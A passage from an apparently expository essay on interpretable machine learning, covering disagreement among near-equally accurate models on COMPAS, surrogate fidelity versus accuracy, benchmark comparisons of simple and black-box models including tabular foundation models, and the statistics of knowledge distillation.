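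Marx and colleagues also measured disagreement on ProPublica's COMPAS data. They found the most accurate linear classifier for predicting re-arrest, then searched for another that was nearly as accurate but disagreed with it as much as possible. A classifier only one percentage point less accurate disagreed with the best one on over 17% of people. By the identity, the best classifier must have been wrong about roughly 47% of those people, which is only slightly better than chance.

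Two models can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Two models that are each wrong 35% of the time could disagree up to 70% of the time, but two very accurate models must agree on most cases. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of models with 75% and 95% accuracy, which must agree at least 70% of the time even if nobody trained one to match the other. High fidelity may therefore mean only that both models predict the outcomes well.

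### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, described a "fidelity-accuracy dilemma" in extracting rules from neural networks. When the network is wrong about a test case, the rules can either copy its answer and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Several researchers had found that their extracted rules predicted new cases better than the original network. Making those rules 100% faithful to the network would have reduced their accuracy to the network's. Stanton and colleagues make the same point about distillation, where a student model can outperform its teacher only if it doesn't fully match it.

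When outcomes are noisy, the dilemma arises in fewer cases than Zhou's description suggests. Suppose COMPAS is wrong about one defendant but right about most people with the same inputs. A rule that uses those inputs must give all of them the same answer, so changing the answer to correct that one mistake would make the rule wrong about most of them. Fidelity and accuracy conflict only at inputs where f is wrong more than half the time. Version (b) of the example has no such inputs, and version (c) has one such cell.

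Zhou advises people who want an accurate and comprehensible model to ignore fidelity, and people who want to understand the network to ignore accuracy. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley (2020) applies this advice to modern explainable AI and argues that a surrogate more accurate than its black box is "an actively bad result" if the black box will stay in use. In version (c), for example, a regulator who studied x1 in place of f would see a better predictor but miss the one group that f usually gets wrong.

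Bewley is mainly concerned with agents, whose actions affect the situations they meet next. The identity assumes that f and g face the same inputs, so it does not apply to agents. In one experiment Bewley describes, researchers trained decision trees to copy car-driving policies. Medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest trees, although the largest reproduced the policies with over 99.9% accuracy on test data. For a classifier, 99.9% fidelity would limit the change in accuracy to 0.1 percentage points. But a driving agent that makes one unusual choice can end up in a situation the original policy never encountered, and its later mistakes can add up.

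### Distill-and-Compare

To learn where a surrogate can disagree with f without losing much accuracy, an analyst has to find out where f is wrong, and the surrogate alone cannot show this. In Distill-and-Compare, Tan and colleagues look for such places by subtracting their additive model of the outcomes from their additive model of the score, one feature at a time. A positive difference means that the score assigns more risk to that value of the feature than the outcomes support. Tan and colleagues first rescaled two of the four scores they studied to line up with the observed outcome rates, because a distorted scale could otherwise look like a disagreement about risk.

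Besides the difference for teenagers, the method found that the COMPAS score model rated women as riskier than the outcomes supported and men as less risky. It also rated African Americans as riskier than the outcomes supported and white people as less risky, although Tan and colleagues warn that the outcomes may themselves reflect historical discrimination. The models also differed for people over 70, but they were only 0.5% of the sample. The 18- to 20-year-olds were 3% of it, so even if a surrogate disagreed with COMPAS about all of them, those disagreements could change overall accuracy by at most three points.

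These comparisons show where COMPAS may be wrong, but not why. Tan and colleagues found strong interactions between very young age and other features, including gender and the seriousness of the charge. If COMPAS cannot represent these interactions, it may have to give nearly all teenagers a low score. Inputs missing from the public data could also be responsible. Tan and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the two models tended to make large errors about the same people, as they would if both lacked an important input. The correlation between their errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. Adding 3,000 people to the score model's training data reduced its typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98 points, so a shortage of cases was probably not the main problem.

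The method worked well on a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released sixteen features and said the score used only eight of them. The score model gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give them importance, which suggests the police had left out useful information.

Tan and colleagues also repeated both tasks with simpler and more complicated models. The table gives the root-mean-square error in matching the score and the probability of ranking someone who had the outcome above someone who did not.

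| | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, matching error (scale 2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Lending Club, ranking of defaults | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Chicago, matching error (scale 0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Chicago, ranking of outcomes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

In both datasets, more complicated models matched the score better but did not predict the outcomes better, as one would expect if simplicity reduces fidelity but not accuracy. The New York police data showed the opposite. All the models matched the simple three-feature score almost perfectly, while the random forest ranked the real outcomes slightly better than the linear model did (0.87 compared with 0.84, a difference close to the margin of error). A fixed model can be simpler than the pattern in the outcomes, in which case a simple model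 can match the fixed model more easily than it can predict the outcomes.

### The two meanings of "accuracy"

Rudin and colleagues claim that one should expect to lose accuracy when explaining a black box but not when building an interpretable model. If "accuracy" means fidelity, the loss from explaining is the whole disagreement rate, 25 points in every version of the four-cell example. But an interpretable model from the same class must disagree with f at least as often as the best surrogate does. The rule x1 has 75% fidelity whether the analyst found it by studying f or by studying outcomes, and its disagreement with f is a defect only if someone uses x1 to describe f.

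If "accuracy" means agreement with outcomes, x1 loses 25 points in (a), loses 2.5 in (b) and gains 2.5 in (c), again regardless of how the analyst found it. A simple model can therefore be more or less accurate than the black box, whether it was built to explain the black box or to replace it. The claim that explaining a black box reduces accuracy while building an interpretable model does not is easiest to defend if "accuracy" means agreement with f in the first half and agreement with outcomes in the second. A surrogate usually fails to match f, while a simple model trained on noisy outcomes often predicts them about as well as f does.

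Predictive accuracy can still differ, because the analyst may choose a different member of G depending on the target. The member with the lowest error on outcomes is, by definition, at least as accurate as the most faithful surrogate. In (b), an analyst with enough outcomes will choose x1 and lose 2.5 points compared with f, while an analyst who fits f's yes-or-no outputs may choose x2 and lose 20. With few outcomes, the surrogate may be more accurate than a model learned from those outcomes, because the analyst can use f to label as many cases as needed.

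## Measured comparisons of interpretable and black-box models

Theory alone cannot settle whether there is a general trade-off, because the accuracy a simple model loses when trained on outcomes depends on the data. Researchers have compared simple and complicated models on real datasets for decades. The accuracy gaps are often small for tables of meaningful features, but some simple models do much worse than others, and a new kind of neural network has recently widened the gaps.

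### Breiman's forests and Hoadley's scorecard

Breiman, the statistician who named the Rashomon effect, made the best-known case for a trade-off in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", and called this the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

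His main evidence was a comparison of random forests with single CART trees on ten datasets. These are the percentages of test cases that each method got wrong, starting with the largest gap and leaving out one dataset on which both were almost perfect:

| Dataset | CART tree | Random forest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 10.9 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 | 8.4 |
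| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 1.1 |

The forest was more accurate on every dataset and often halved the error. The largest gaps were for letters and digits, which a person can normally identify at a glance. For diabetes, even the forest misclassified nearly a quarter of the cases, and it lowered the error by only 1.1 percentage points. These results fit Rudin's distinction between noisy and non-noisy problems. The glass data do not, because the forest misclassified 22% of the samples but still lowered the error by 8.4 points. With only 214 samples of six kinds of glass, the high error may come from a shortage of data rather than noise.

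Breiman also studied 155 hepatitis patients, using 19 variables to predict who would survive. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time and the forest 12.3%. He then used the forest to pick out the most important variables, and a logistic regression on just one of them was wrong 15.7% of the time. Dropping 18 variables had improved the simple model and left it 3.4 points behind the forest, or about five patients. (The 15.7% may be slightly flattering, since Breiman chose the variable with the help of the same patients.)

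Bruce Hoadley, a researcher at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac (now FICO), disagreed in a comment published with the paper. His company used scorecards, which are additive models that divide each feature into ranges, give each range a number of points and add up the points. Hoadley had built an unusually large one for a dataset with 36 features. Every version with 27 or more features did equally well on the test data, so he kept 27, which required 162 weights. Adding interactions between features did not improve it. A colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights did slightly worse on the same data.

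Hoadley's results only partly support Rudin's 2025 essay, which cites him as someone who had already seen that there was no trade-off. A typical scorecard at his company had about 15 features, and his "Fat Scorecard" beat a thinner one on all four of his test samples, including samples from one, two and three years later. Keeping the model additive did not reduce accuracy, but making it sparse apparently did. A clerk could still score an applicant by hand with the Fat Scorecard in a few minutes, though few people could keep all 162 weights in mind. Hoadley gave no error rates and did not claim that the result would hold for every dataset.

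Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception, and that in credit rating and stock prediction interpretability is a secondary goal that "can be finessed". He described a money manager who predicted stocks with large neural networks and explained them to clients using binary trees fitted to the networks' inputs and outputs. Those trees were surrogates for the networks, whereas Hoadley's claim was about models trained on outcomes. The example does not show whether a tree trained on the stock prices themselves would have predicted them as well as the networks did.

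### The DARPA chart

The trade-off later became a standard picture, as in a chart that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, included when it invited proposals for its programme on explainable AI. The chart, which has no scale on either axis, shows learning methods becoming less accurate as they become more explainable. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, an early version of the paper that defines an explanation as a separate model, Rudin (2018) points out that the chart was not generated from data.

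Rudin also doubts that a fair experiment would produce such a smooth curve. Comparing CART, an algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 would show little about interpretable models in general. One can always produce a trade-off artificially by removing parts of a complex model until it becomes less accurate, but that procedure is closer to simplifying a fixed model than to training a simple one on outcomes. These objections show that the chart is not evidence, but showing that its trend is wrong would take measurements.

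### Loans and rearrests

For a 2018 contest, FICO released credit histories with 23 features and a record of who had defaulted. Rudin recalled in a 2026 keynote that the organisers told entrants to build black boxes and then explain them, because the organisers assumed that no interpretable model could be as accurate. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, by Rudin and colleagues, gives the results of seven methods over ten test folds, separate portions of the data that take turns as the test set. The last column is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.

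| Method | Accuracy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 ± 0.020 | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 ± 0.023 | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 0.727 ± 0.023 | 0.799 |
| Boosted trees | 0.723 ± 0.024 | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.722 ± 0.022 | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 0.720 ± 0.029 | 0.795 |
| Random forest | 0.697 ± 0.017 | 0.757 |

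Six of the seven models scored within two percentage points of one another. The additive model, which is interpretable, scored highest, but its lead over the boosted trees is smaller than the variation in either result. Much smaller models performed about as well. A decision tree with seven leaves was right about 72% of the time, and an additive model with 11 features and no interactions was right 72.3% of the time.

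These ties are more informative than a tie on the COMPAS data. Defaulters and non-defaulters are roughly balanced in the FICO data, so a constant prediction would be right only about half the time, and all the models have clearly learned more than that. The main weakness is that Rudin's group both helped develop the winning model and reported the comparison. The random forest that finished 3.4 points behind logistic regression may also have needed more tuning.

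The three-rule list that matches COMPAS is weaker evidence, because COMPAS may itself be a simple model kept secret. Rudin also cites studies from 2013 and 2017 that compared many machine-learning methods for predicting recidivism, using several definitions of the outcome and several types of crime. Interpretable and standard methods were about equally accurate. The short list was not a lucky find, since many sparse models perform well on the COMPAS data. An algorithm called TreeFARMS, which lists every sparse tree whose penalised error is close to the minimum, found 1,365 such trees.

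### Greedy trees and optimal trees

The seven-leaf tree for the FICO data came from GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees). Unlike greedy methods such as CART, GOSDT does not choose each split only by its immediate benefit, which can miss features that are useful only in combination. Suppose the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two features is 1, and all four combinations are equally common. A four-leaf tree that splits on both features is always right. But splitting on either feature alone leaves both halves evenly divided between "yes" and "no", so a greedy method may start with an irrelevant third feature that happens to match a few more training labels.

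GOSDT searches for the optimal decision tree, as CORELS does for rule lists, by minimizing training error plus a penalty λ for each leaf. It covers every tree that can be built from a set of yes-or-no features. There are far too many to check one by one, so it uses bounds to discard whole groups. If λ is 0.01 and the best tree so far has nine leaves and a training error of 20%, its total is 0.29. No tree with 29 or more leaves can beat that, even with no errors, so the search can skip them all. Similar bounds rule out smaller trees whose finished leaves already contain too many errors. When no trees remain to check, GOSDT has proved that its best tree has the lowest possible total.

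Rudin and colleagues illustrate the difference between CART and GOSDT with Monk 2, a classic test problem. CART's tree has 16 leaves and classifies 69.4% of the test cases correctly, while GOSDT's optimal tree has nine leaves and classifies 73.2% correctly.

But neither tree does well on Monk 2, an artificial, noise-free puzzle in which the answer is "yes" when exactly two of six features take their first value. Always answering "no" is right for 67.1% of the 432 possible cases, and CART beats that by only about two percentage points and GOSDT by about six. A rule that counted the features taking their first value would always be right, but a small tree is poorly suited to counting, even when it is better optimised.

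Evidence from real data suggests that optimal trees are more useful for their small size than for their accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven interpretable methods on 79 yes-or-no prediction problems, including GOSDT (an optimal-tree method) and greedy trees with a depth of at most six. An additive method scored slightly higher than the rest and naive Bayes clearly lower, but the scores of the other methods, including both kinds of tree, overlapped heavily. Billa and colleagues also found that methods that optimise directly for sparsity take much longer to train.

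### Additive models, boosted trees and foundation models

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) was the additive method that led in Billa and colleagues' study. It builds the curve for each feature out of many small trees and can add terms for selected pairs of features. On 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a number, the choice of interpretable model mattered much more than it did for yes-or-no outcomes. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best and linear models did worst, so a single accuracy figure can't describe interpretable models as a group.

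The study included no black-box models, so it cannot measure a trade-off. Billa and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Kruschel and co-authors, which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against a trade-off. *TabArena*, a public benchmark for tabular data introduced by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), makes a larger test possible. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. For each method, they tried the default and up to 200 random settings, and also combined the best settings into an ensemble.

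In 2025, tabular foundation models performed best on the smaller datasets. These are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. Given the labelled and unlabelled cases of a new dataset, they predict the missing labels without further training. The TabPFN series is the best-known example.

By late October 2026, such models led the whole benchmark, as the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows. The table below reports improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over datasets. Lower values are better. The EBM and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, are tuned ensembles, and the three foundation models use their default settings.

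| Method | Classification (38 datasets) | Regression (13 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| XGBoost | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| TabPFN-3 | 14.0% | 4.9% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| LimiX-2 | 4.1% | 1.0% |

Linear models were far behind, at 38.7% on regression and 33.8% over all 51 datasets.

As a rough conversion of these gaps, if an EBM ranks a random positive case above a random negative one 80% of the time, the classification averages would put XGBoost at about 80.5%, TabPFN-3 at 82% and LimiX-2 at 84%. On regression, the EBM's typical error would be about 6% larger than XGBoost's and 14% larger than TabPFN-3's.

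One method can beat another on most datasets even when the gap in accuracy is small. TabArena also gives each method an Elo rating, where a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. The ratings imply that XGBoost beats the EBM on 59% of classification datasets and 84% of regression datasets, and that TabPFN-3 beats it on 87% and 98%. The regression ratings are less certain because they rest on only 13 datasets, and the EBM's 95% confidence interval extends 190 points below its estimate.

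The additive form may explain part of the remaining gap. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) observes that additive models lose performance when interactions among many features dominate the data. An EBM can represent interactions between pairs of features, but not a risk that arises only when four conditions occur together.

In the 2026 results, neural networks outperform both boosted trees and additive models on tabular data. This makes part of Rudin's case out of date, since Rudin and colleagues wrote in their 2021 survey that neural networks generally have no advantage on such data. The early lead on small datasets counts especially against the argument from estimation error, which predicts that restricting the model class should help most when data are scarce. Pretraining seems to provide another way to avoid overfitting. The network has already learned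 from other tables which patterns are likely, so the analyst doesn't have to rule out complicated ones in advance.

Pretraining can also produce interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, that takes in a dataset and outputs the curves of an additive model in a single pass. If such systems improve, interpretable models could share some of the gains from pretraining. For now, the leading models are changing quickly. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a November leaderboard of 109 entries, where an updated version of LimiX-2 had an overall Elo of 1,998. The EBM's overall Elo was 1,254 in October.

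### What a leaderboard leaves out

The choice of datasets can decide the result. Breiman's largest gaps came from letters and digits, which TabArena would exclude because it avoids data that come from images. It also excludes data generated by a deterministic function. This makes it a fairer test of Rudin's claim, which is about noisy tables, but its averages still mix datasets with different amounts of noise. Improvability adds to the problem because it measures relative reductions in error, so cutting an error from 2% to 1% counts as 50%, while cutting it from 30% to 29% counts as about 3%. A few datasets with very low error could therefore account for much of a method's lead, even if all the methods tie on the noisy ones.

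TabArena's regression table lists all 99 methods in the October comparison, and none is a single decision tree or a rule list. So the benchmark can show how much accuracy an additive model loses, but it cannot test the claim for models small enough to fit on an index card.

The effort spent on each model also affects the comparison. Hoadley joked about a "Ping-Pong theorem", in which whoever works on the problem last wins. If Fair, Isaac told Breiman how well its best model did, he could beat it with a random forest, and if he then reported his result, the company could beat that with a larger scorecard. Fixed tuning budgets reduce this effect, and Erickson and colleagues took the EBM's range of settings from its developers. But several of the researchers had helped to create competing methods, and one was affiliated with Prior Labs, which develops tabular foundation models. The study's rules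 also affect the ranking. In the original results, the top three methods would all have fallen behind the fourth if nobody had combined their settings into ensembles.

Averaging models with different settings can make a classifier harder to read, because an average of the probabilities predicted by additive classifiers is not quite additive. An average of additive regressions is still additive. With a single tuned setting, EBM had an overall Elo of 1,220, 34 points below the ensemble, so the published gap slightly understates the performance lost by using the simpler version.

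No leaderboard measures whether people understand the models. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers often rely on "you'll know it when you see it". They observed that some papers declare a class of models interpretable, such as gradient boosted trees, and then optimise within it. XGBoost builds gradient boosted trees, so the same kind of model can count as interpretable in one study and as a black box in another. Billa and colleagues accept that they cannot compare interpretability across different kinds of model, so they compare trees only with trees, by number of nodes, and linear models only with linear models, by number of non-zero weights.

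In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and co-authors used two public-policy problems to test how well people could anticipate a model's output or identify its most important feature. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They also found that people could understand black-box models about as well as supposedly interpretable ones, perhaps because extra information about a model can confuse its users. This undermines both the trade-off and the usual defence of interpretable models, since both assume that researchers can tell from a model's form whether people will understand it.

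Whether a small gap in accuracy matters depends on how people use the predictions. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, half a percentage point of accuracy means 500 more correct predictions, which could be worth a good deal of money. But a test sample usually comes from the same period as the training data, and conditions change. Hoadley reported that Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its core products every 18 to 24 months for this reason. TabArena deliberately leaves out data that change over time, so a half-point lead on its leaderboard could disappear or grow over a year of use.

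### Finding errors in the data

All these comparisons hold the data fixed. Rudin and colleagues argue that they therefore miss the main practical benefit of an interpretable model. Someone who can read a model may notice that it relies on something absurd, correct the data or the objective, and retrain it. On this view, interpretability often improves accuracy, but benchmarks cannot measure this improvement because their datasets stay the same between training runs.

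Rudin's main example is the New York power-grid project, in which the engineers' corrections improved the predictions. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data, whereas Rudin describes the gains from reprocessing the data as significant. The team also found false assumptions about how the records were generated. By the end, the most accurate models were sparse and used features the team had developed during the project.

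The argument is plausible and has some support from other people's experience. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree for delays in criminal trials. One split singled out a slow district, and Breiman heard a judge remark that he had known the people there were dragging their feet, a remark that a forest of 100 trees would not have prompted. Hoadley's company adjusted the weights in its scorecards by hand to overcome known weaknesses in the data, and could require the score to fall as certain signs of late payment increased. Errors in a person's own record are also easier to catch when a rule uses only age and prior offences than when a score depends on more than a hundred answers.

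But the evidence is mostly anecdotes from people who built the models. In the power-grid project, no second team analysed the same records with a black box and post hoc explanations, so nobody knows how many of the faults that team would have found. Reading a model can also mislead. The Colorado judge recognised something he already believed, which did not show that it was true.

Explanations of black boxes can also expose faults. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on some of the images, instead of the medical content, and says that even an explainable model would have revealed this. Finding errors is therefore a reason to look inside a model, but it favours interpretable models only where explanations would miss the fault. A surrogate will miss a fault that affects cases on which it disagrees with the black box.

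## Distillation: when learning from a model beats learning from labels

The simple models in those comparisons learned from recorded outcomes. In distillation, a simple model (the student) learns from the outputs of a complicated one (the teacher) and then makes the predictions in its place, as when the court fits a tree to the COMPAS scores and cancels its COMPAS licence. The student learns to match f, as a surrogate does, but its purpose is to predict y, so its accuracy matters more than its fidelity.

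Training a simple model on a teacher model's predictions instead of recorded outcomes doesn't improve its accuracy when recorded outcomes are plentiful. But when data are limited, it often predicts outcomes better than the same kind of model trained on the recorded ones. The teacher's ability to label extra cases is only part of the reason.

### Soft labels and variance

Suppose people with certain inputs have a 0.7 chance of being re-arrested. Each person's record is 1 if they were re-arrested and 0 if they weren't. As an estimate of that chance, a single record is right on average but has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A teacher that outputs 0.75 for these people has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025. The average of n independent records has a variance of 0.21/n, so matching the teacher's error takes the records of 84 people with the same inputs.

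A soft label is a predicted probability used as a training target. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* that soft labels help because a student should minimise a loss that weights each possible outcome by its true probability. Recorded labels give all the weight to whatever happened, while soft labels use the teacher's probabilities as weights. If a student predicts a 0.6 chance of rearrest for someone whose true chance is 0.7, its logarithmic loss on the recorded label is 0.51 if the police arrest the person again and 0.92 if they do not. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is 0.63 either way.

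Menon and colleagues prove that soft labels from a teacher that knows the true probabilities leave any given student's average training loss unchanged and never increase its variance. The variance falls unless the inputs determine the outcome or the student's loss doesn't depend on the outcome. They tested this by training logistic regression students on 5 to 500 cases of artificial data with ten inputs, where the best possible predictor would be right about 78.5% of the time. On small samples, students trained on the true probabilities were noticeably more accurate than those trained on yes-or-no labels, and the gain shrank as the number of cases grew.

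Soft labels can also show which rule is better when yes-or-no outputs cannot, as with x1 and x2 in version (b) of the four-cell example. If f also output the true probabilities, an analyst could calculate each rule's error rate without any outcome data.

### The teacher's bias

Real teachers do not know the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues therefore derive a limit for imperfect ones:

average of (training loss − true loss)² ≤ V/N + c × (average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones)²

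Here N is the number of training cases, V is the variance of the soft-label loss across cases, and c is a constant. More cases shrink the first term but not the second. A student trained on a million outputs of 0.75 will learn 0.75, whereas averaging 8,400 records gives a squared error of 0.000025, a hundredth of the teacher's.

This bias doesn't always reduce accuracy. Suppose one leaf of a tree contains 19 training cases whose true chance of re-arrest is 0.6. The majority of their records will give the wrong prediction about 19% of the time, while a teacher that outputs 0.55 will always give the right one. But if the true chance is 0.52 and the teacher outputs 0.47, the student will wrongly predict "no re-arrest" no matter how many outputs it learns from, whereas the majority of 2,500 records would be right about 98% of the time. The wrong prediction lowers accuracy for those people by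 only four percentage points.

An analyst can also combine the two sources. An equally weighted average of the mean label from 84 records and the teacher's 0.75 has an expected squared error of 0.00125, half that of either alone. Many distillation methods similarly train on a mixture of labels and teacher outputs. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes earlier work by Das and Sanghavi identifying settings where such a mixture makes the student more accurate.

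Since the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, an accurate teacher isn't necessarily a good one. Menon and colleagues made teachers with identical yes-or-no predictions but distorted probabilities. A true chance of 0.7 became about 0.95 in the most overconfident teacher and just over 0.5 in the most underconfident. The students of the undistorted teacher were the most accurate. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Deeper neural networks classified the photographs more accurately, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate eight-layer student.

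The teacher can be a decision tree instead of a neural network. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues trained trees of different depths on 5,000 artificial cases arranged like a checkerboard, and distilled each into a tree of depth four. The best teacher had a depth of six. Deeper trees could represent the checkerboard better, but their probabilities varied more from one training sample to the next.

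A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide the teacher's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, by a number called the temperature. For a yes-or-no outcome, a temperature of 2 turns a probability of 99% into 91%, and a temperature of 3 turns it into 82%. When Menon and colleagues distilled a 32-layer network into a 14-layer one, the teacher's probabilities were best at a temperature of 2, but the student was most accurate at a temperature of 3.

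This analysis assumes that teacher and student learn from different cases. If a teacher has memorised its training labels, its outputs on those cases repeat the noise in those labels. One solution is to train several teachers, each on part of the data, and have each one label only the cases it was not trained on.

*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that the reduction in variance follows directly from a standard law of probability and doesn't explain why the student becomes more accurate. The objection is only partly right, because Menon and colleagues connect lower variance to a better guarantee on new cases. But that guarantee is an upper limit on a smooth loss, and they acknowledge that their limit for imperfect teachers may be loose. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) supports the general pattern. It concludes that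 teachers closer to the true probabilities make the student's training steps less variable, and it reports higher accuracy in experiments.

### Trees trained both ways

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained soft decision trees with and without a teacher. Each branching point in these trees multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of going right. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the possible answers, and the tree uses the leaf that a case is most likely to reach. Frosst and Hinton chose the size of the tree in advance and adjusted all its weights together.

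They wanted a teacher because trees run short of data as they grow, and theirs were eight or nine levels deep. A network can label extra cases, as in TREPAN, but its soft labels can help even without them. For the digits, Frosst and Hinton used targets that combined the network's predictions with the true labels. These are the percentages of test cases that each model got right:

| Dataset | Soft tree, labels only | Soft tree with a teacher | Teacher |
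|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45 | 96.76 | 99.21 |
| Connect Four positions | 78.63 | 80.60 | not given |
| Capital letters | 78.0 | 81.0 | 95.9 |

The teacher improved the tree by two or three points each time. On the digits this closed about half the gap between tree and network. On the letters it closed only about a sixth, and the distilled tree was still almost 15 points behind its teacher. A teacher can reduce a student's estimation error, but it can't remove the approximation error of the student's model class.

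The network's soft labels probably helped on the digits because their errors carried information about which shapes are similar. A soft label that gives a 7 some probability of being a 1 reflects the resemblance between the two, which a plain label does not. Variance from noisy outcomes cannot explain the gain, because a handwritten 7 is nearly always a 7. The true probabilities are therefore close to 0 and 1, and a perfect teacher's soft labels would be almost the same as the recorded labels, so the theorem about variance guarantees almost no improvement.

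A teacher can also pass on some of what it learned from data the student never sees. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a large network trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels made 67 test errors, while a smaller network trained on the unshifted digits made 146. Training the smaller network to match the large one's soft labels as well reduced its errors to 74, even though it still saw no shifted digits.

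Soft trees are not very simple. Each branching point has a weight for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, so a path through eight branching points involves more than 6,000 weights, and nobody could work through a prediction by hand in a few minutes. Frosst and Hinton display the weights as pictures, in which a reader can sometimes see, for example, which strokes distinguish a 3 from an 8.

Distillation also helps ordinary decision trees. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) fitted standard CART trees to a network's logits on MNIST and Connect Four. They report that these trees were about 1% to 5% more accurate than trees of the same depth trained on labels. They chose logits because differences between unlikely answers are hard to see in probabilities. Probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion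 are both practically zero, but their logits differ by about seven.

None of these datasets consists of noisy records about people. The variance argument implies that a teacher with good probabilities should be especially useful for small sets of such records. But the teacher has to learn from the same few records unless it has another source of information, such as pretraining.

### PAC-distillation

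Having a copy of the fixed model can also help when there is no noise. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies this by adapting a standard definition of learning, PAC ("probably approximately correct"). In both the standard definition and the adapted one, f belongs to a known class F and the algorithm must return a simple model g from G. For every population and every f in F, with probability at least 1 − δ, g must disagree with f on at most a share ε of the population.

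| | PAC-learning | PAC-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | the population and f | the population |
| Given | random inputs and f's output for each | random inputs and f itself |
| Goal | P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε | P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε |

Distillation is never harder than learning by these definitions, because anyone who has f can compute the labels and run the learning algorithm. It can be much easier. Boix-Adserà calls F perfectly distillable into G if some algorithm can reach any desired ε and δ. If the possible inputs can be listed one by one, even in an endless list, this number of random inputs is then enough:

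n = ln(1/δ)/ε, rounded up

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300 cases, regardless of how many models G contains. The earlier limit for learning from noise-free labels gives about 7,200 cases for the same ε and δ and a class of 10³⁰ models.

The algorithm needs so few samples because perfect distillability implies that for any finite set of inputs, G contains a model that matches f on all of them. For example, f might always output 0, while each model in G outputs 0 up to some whole number and 1 above it. No model in G equals f, but a model with a high enough threshold is nearly as good. The algorithm draws 300 inputs and picks a threshold above the largest. It fails only if more than 1% of the population lies beyond every input it drew, which has a probability below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the algorithm needs no samples, because some model in G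 is identical to f.

This condition rarely holds for a surrogate that is small enough to read. In the agnostic version of the problem, G may contain no good match, and the algorithm only has to come within ε of the best model in G. Boix-Adserà proves that this can take at least m/(20,000ε²) random inputs when there are 2m possible inputs. With two million possible inputs and ε = 0.01, the bound is 500,000 random inputs.

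In the proof, f again always outputs 0, so the algorithm has nothing to learn about f. The inputs come in m pairs, and every model in G outputs 1 for exactly one member of each pair, so it is wrong about that member. The best model is wrong about the rarer member of each pair. To find this model, the algorithm has to learn which member of each pair is rarer, which takes many samples when the two are almost equally common. For other classes, no finite number of samples is enough.

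The agnostic result shows a limit to the advantage of running f as often as one likes. Running f on invented inputs shows what it predicts for them, but not how common they are among real people. A surrogate that has to make some mistakes should make them on inputs that are rare in the population, and identifying those inputs requires a sample of that population. The sample doesn't need recorded outcomes, so it is usually easier to collect than training data.

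### From network to tree

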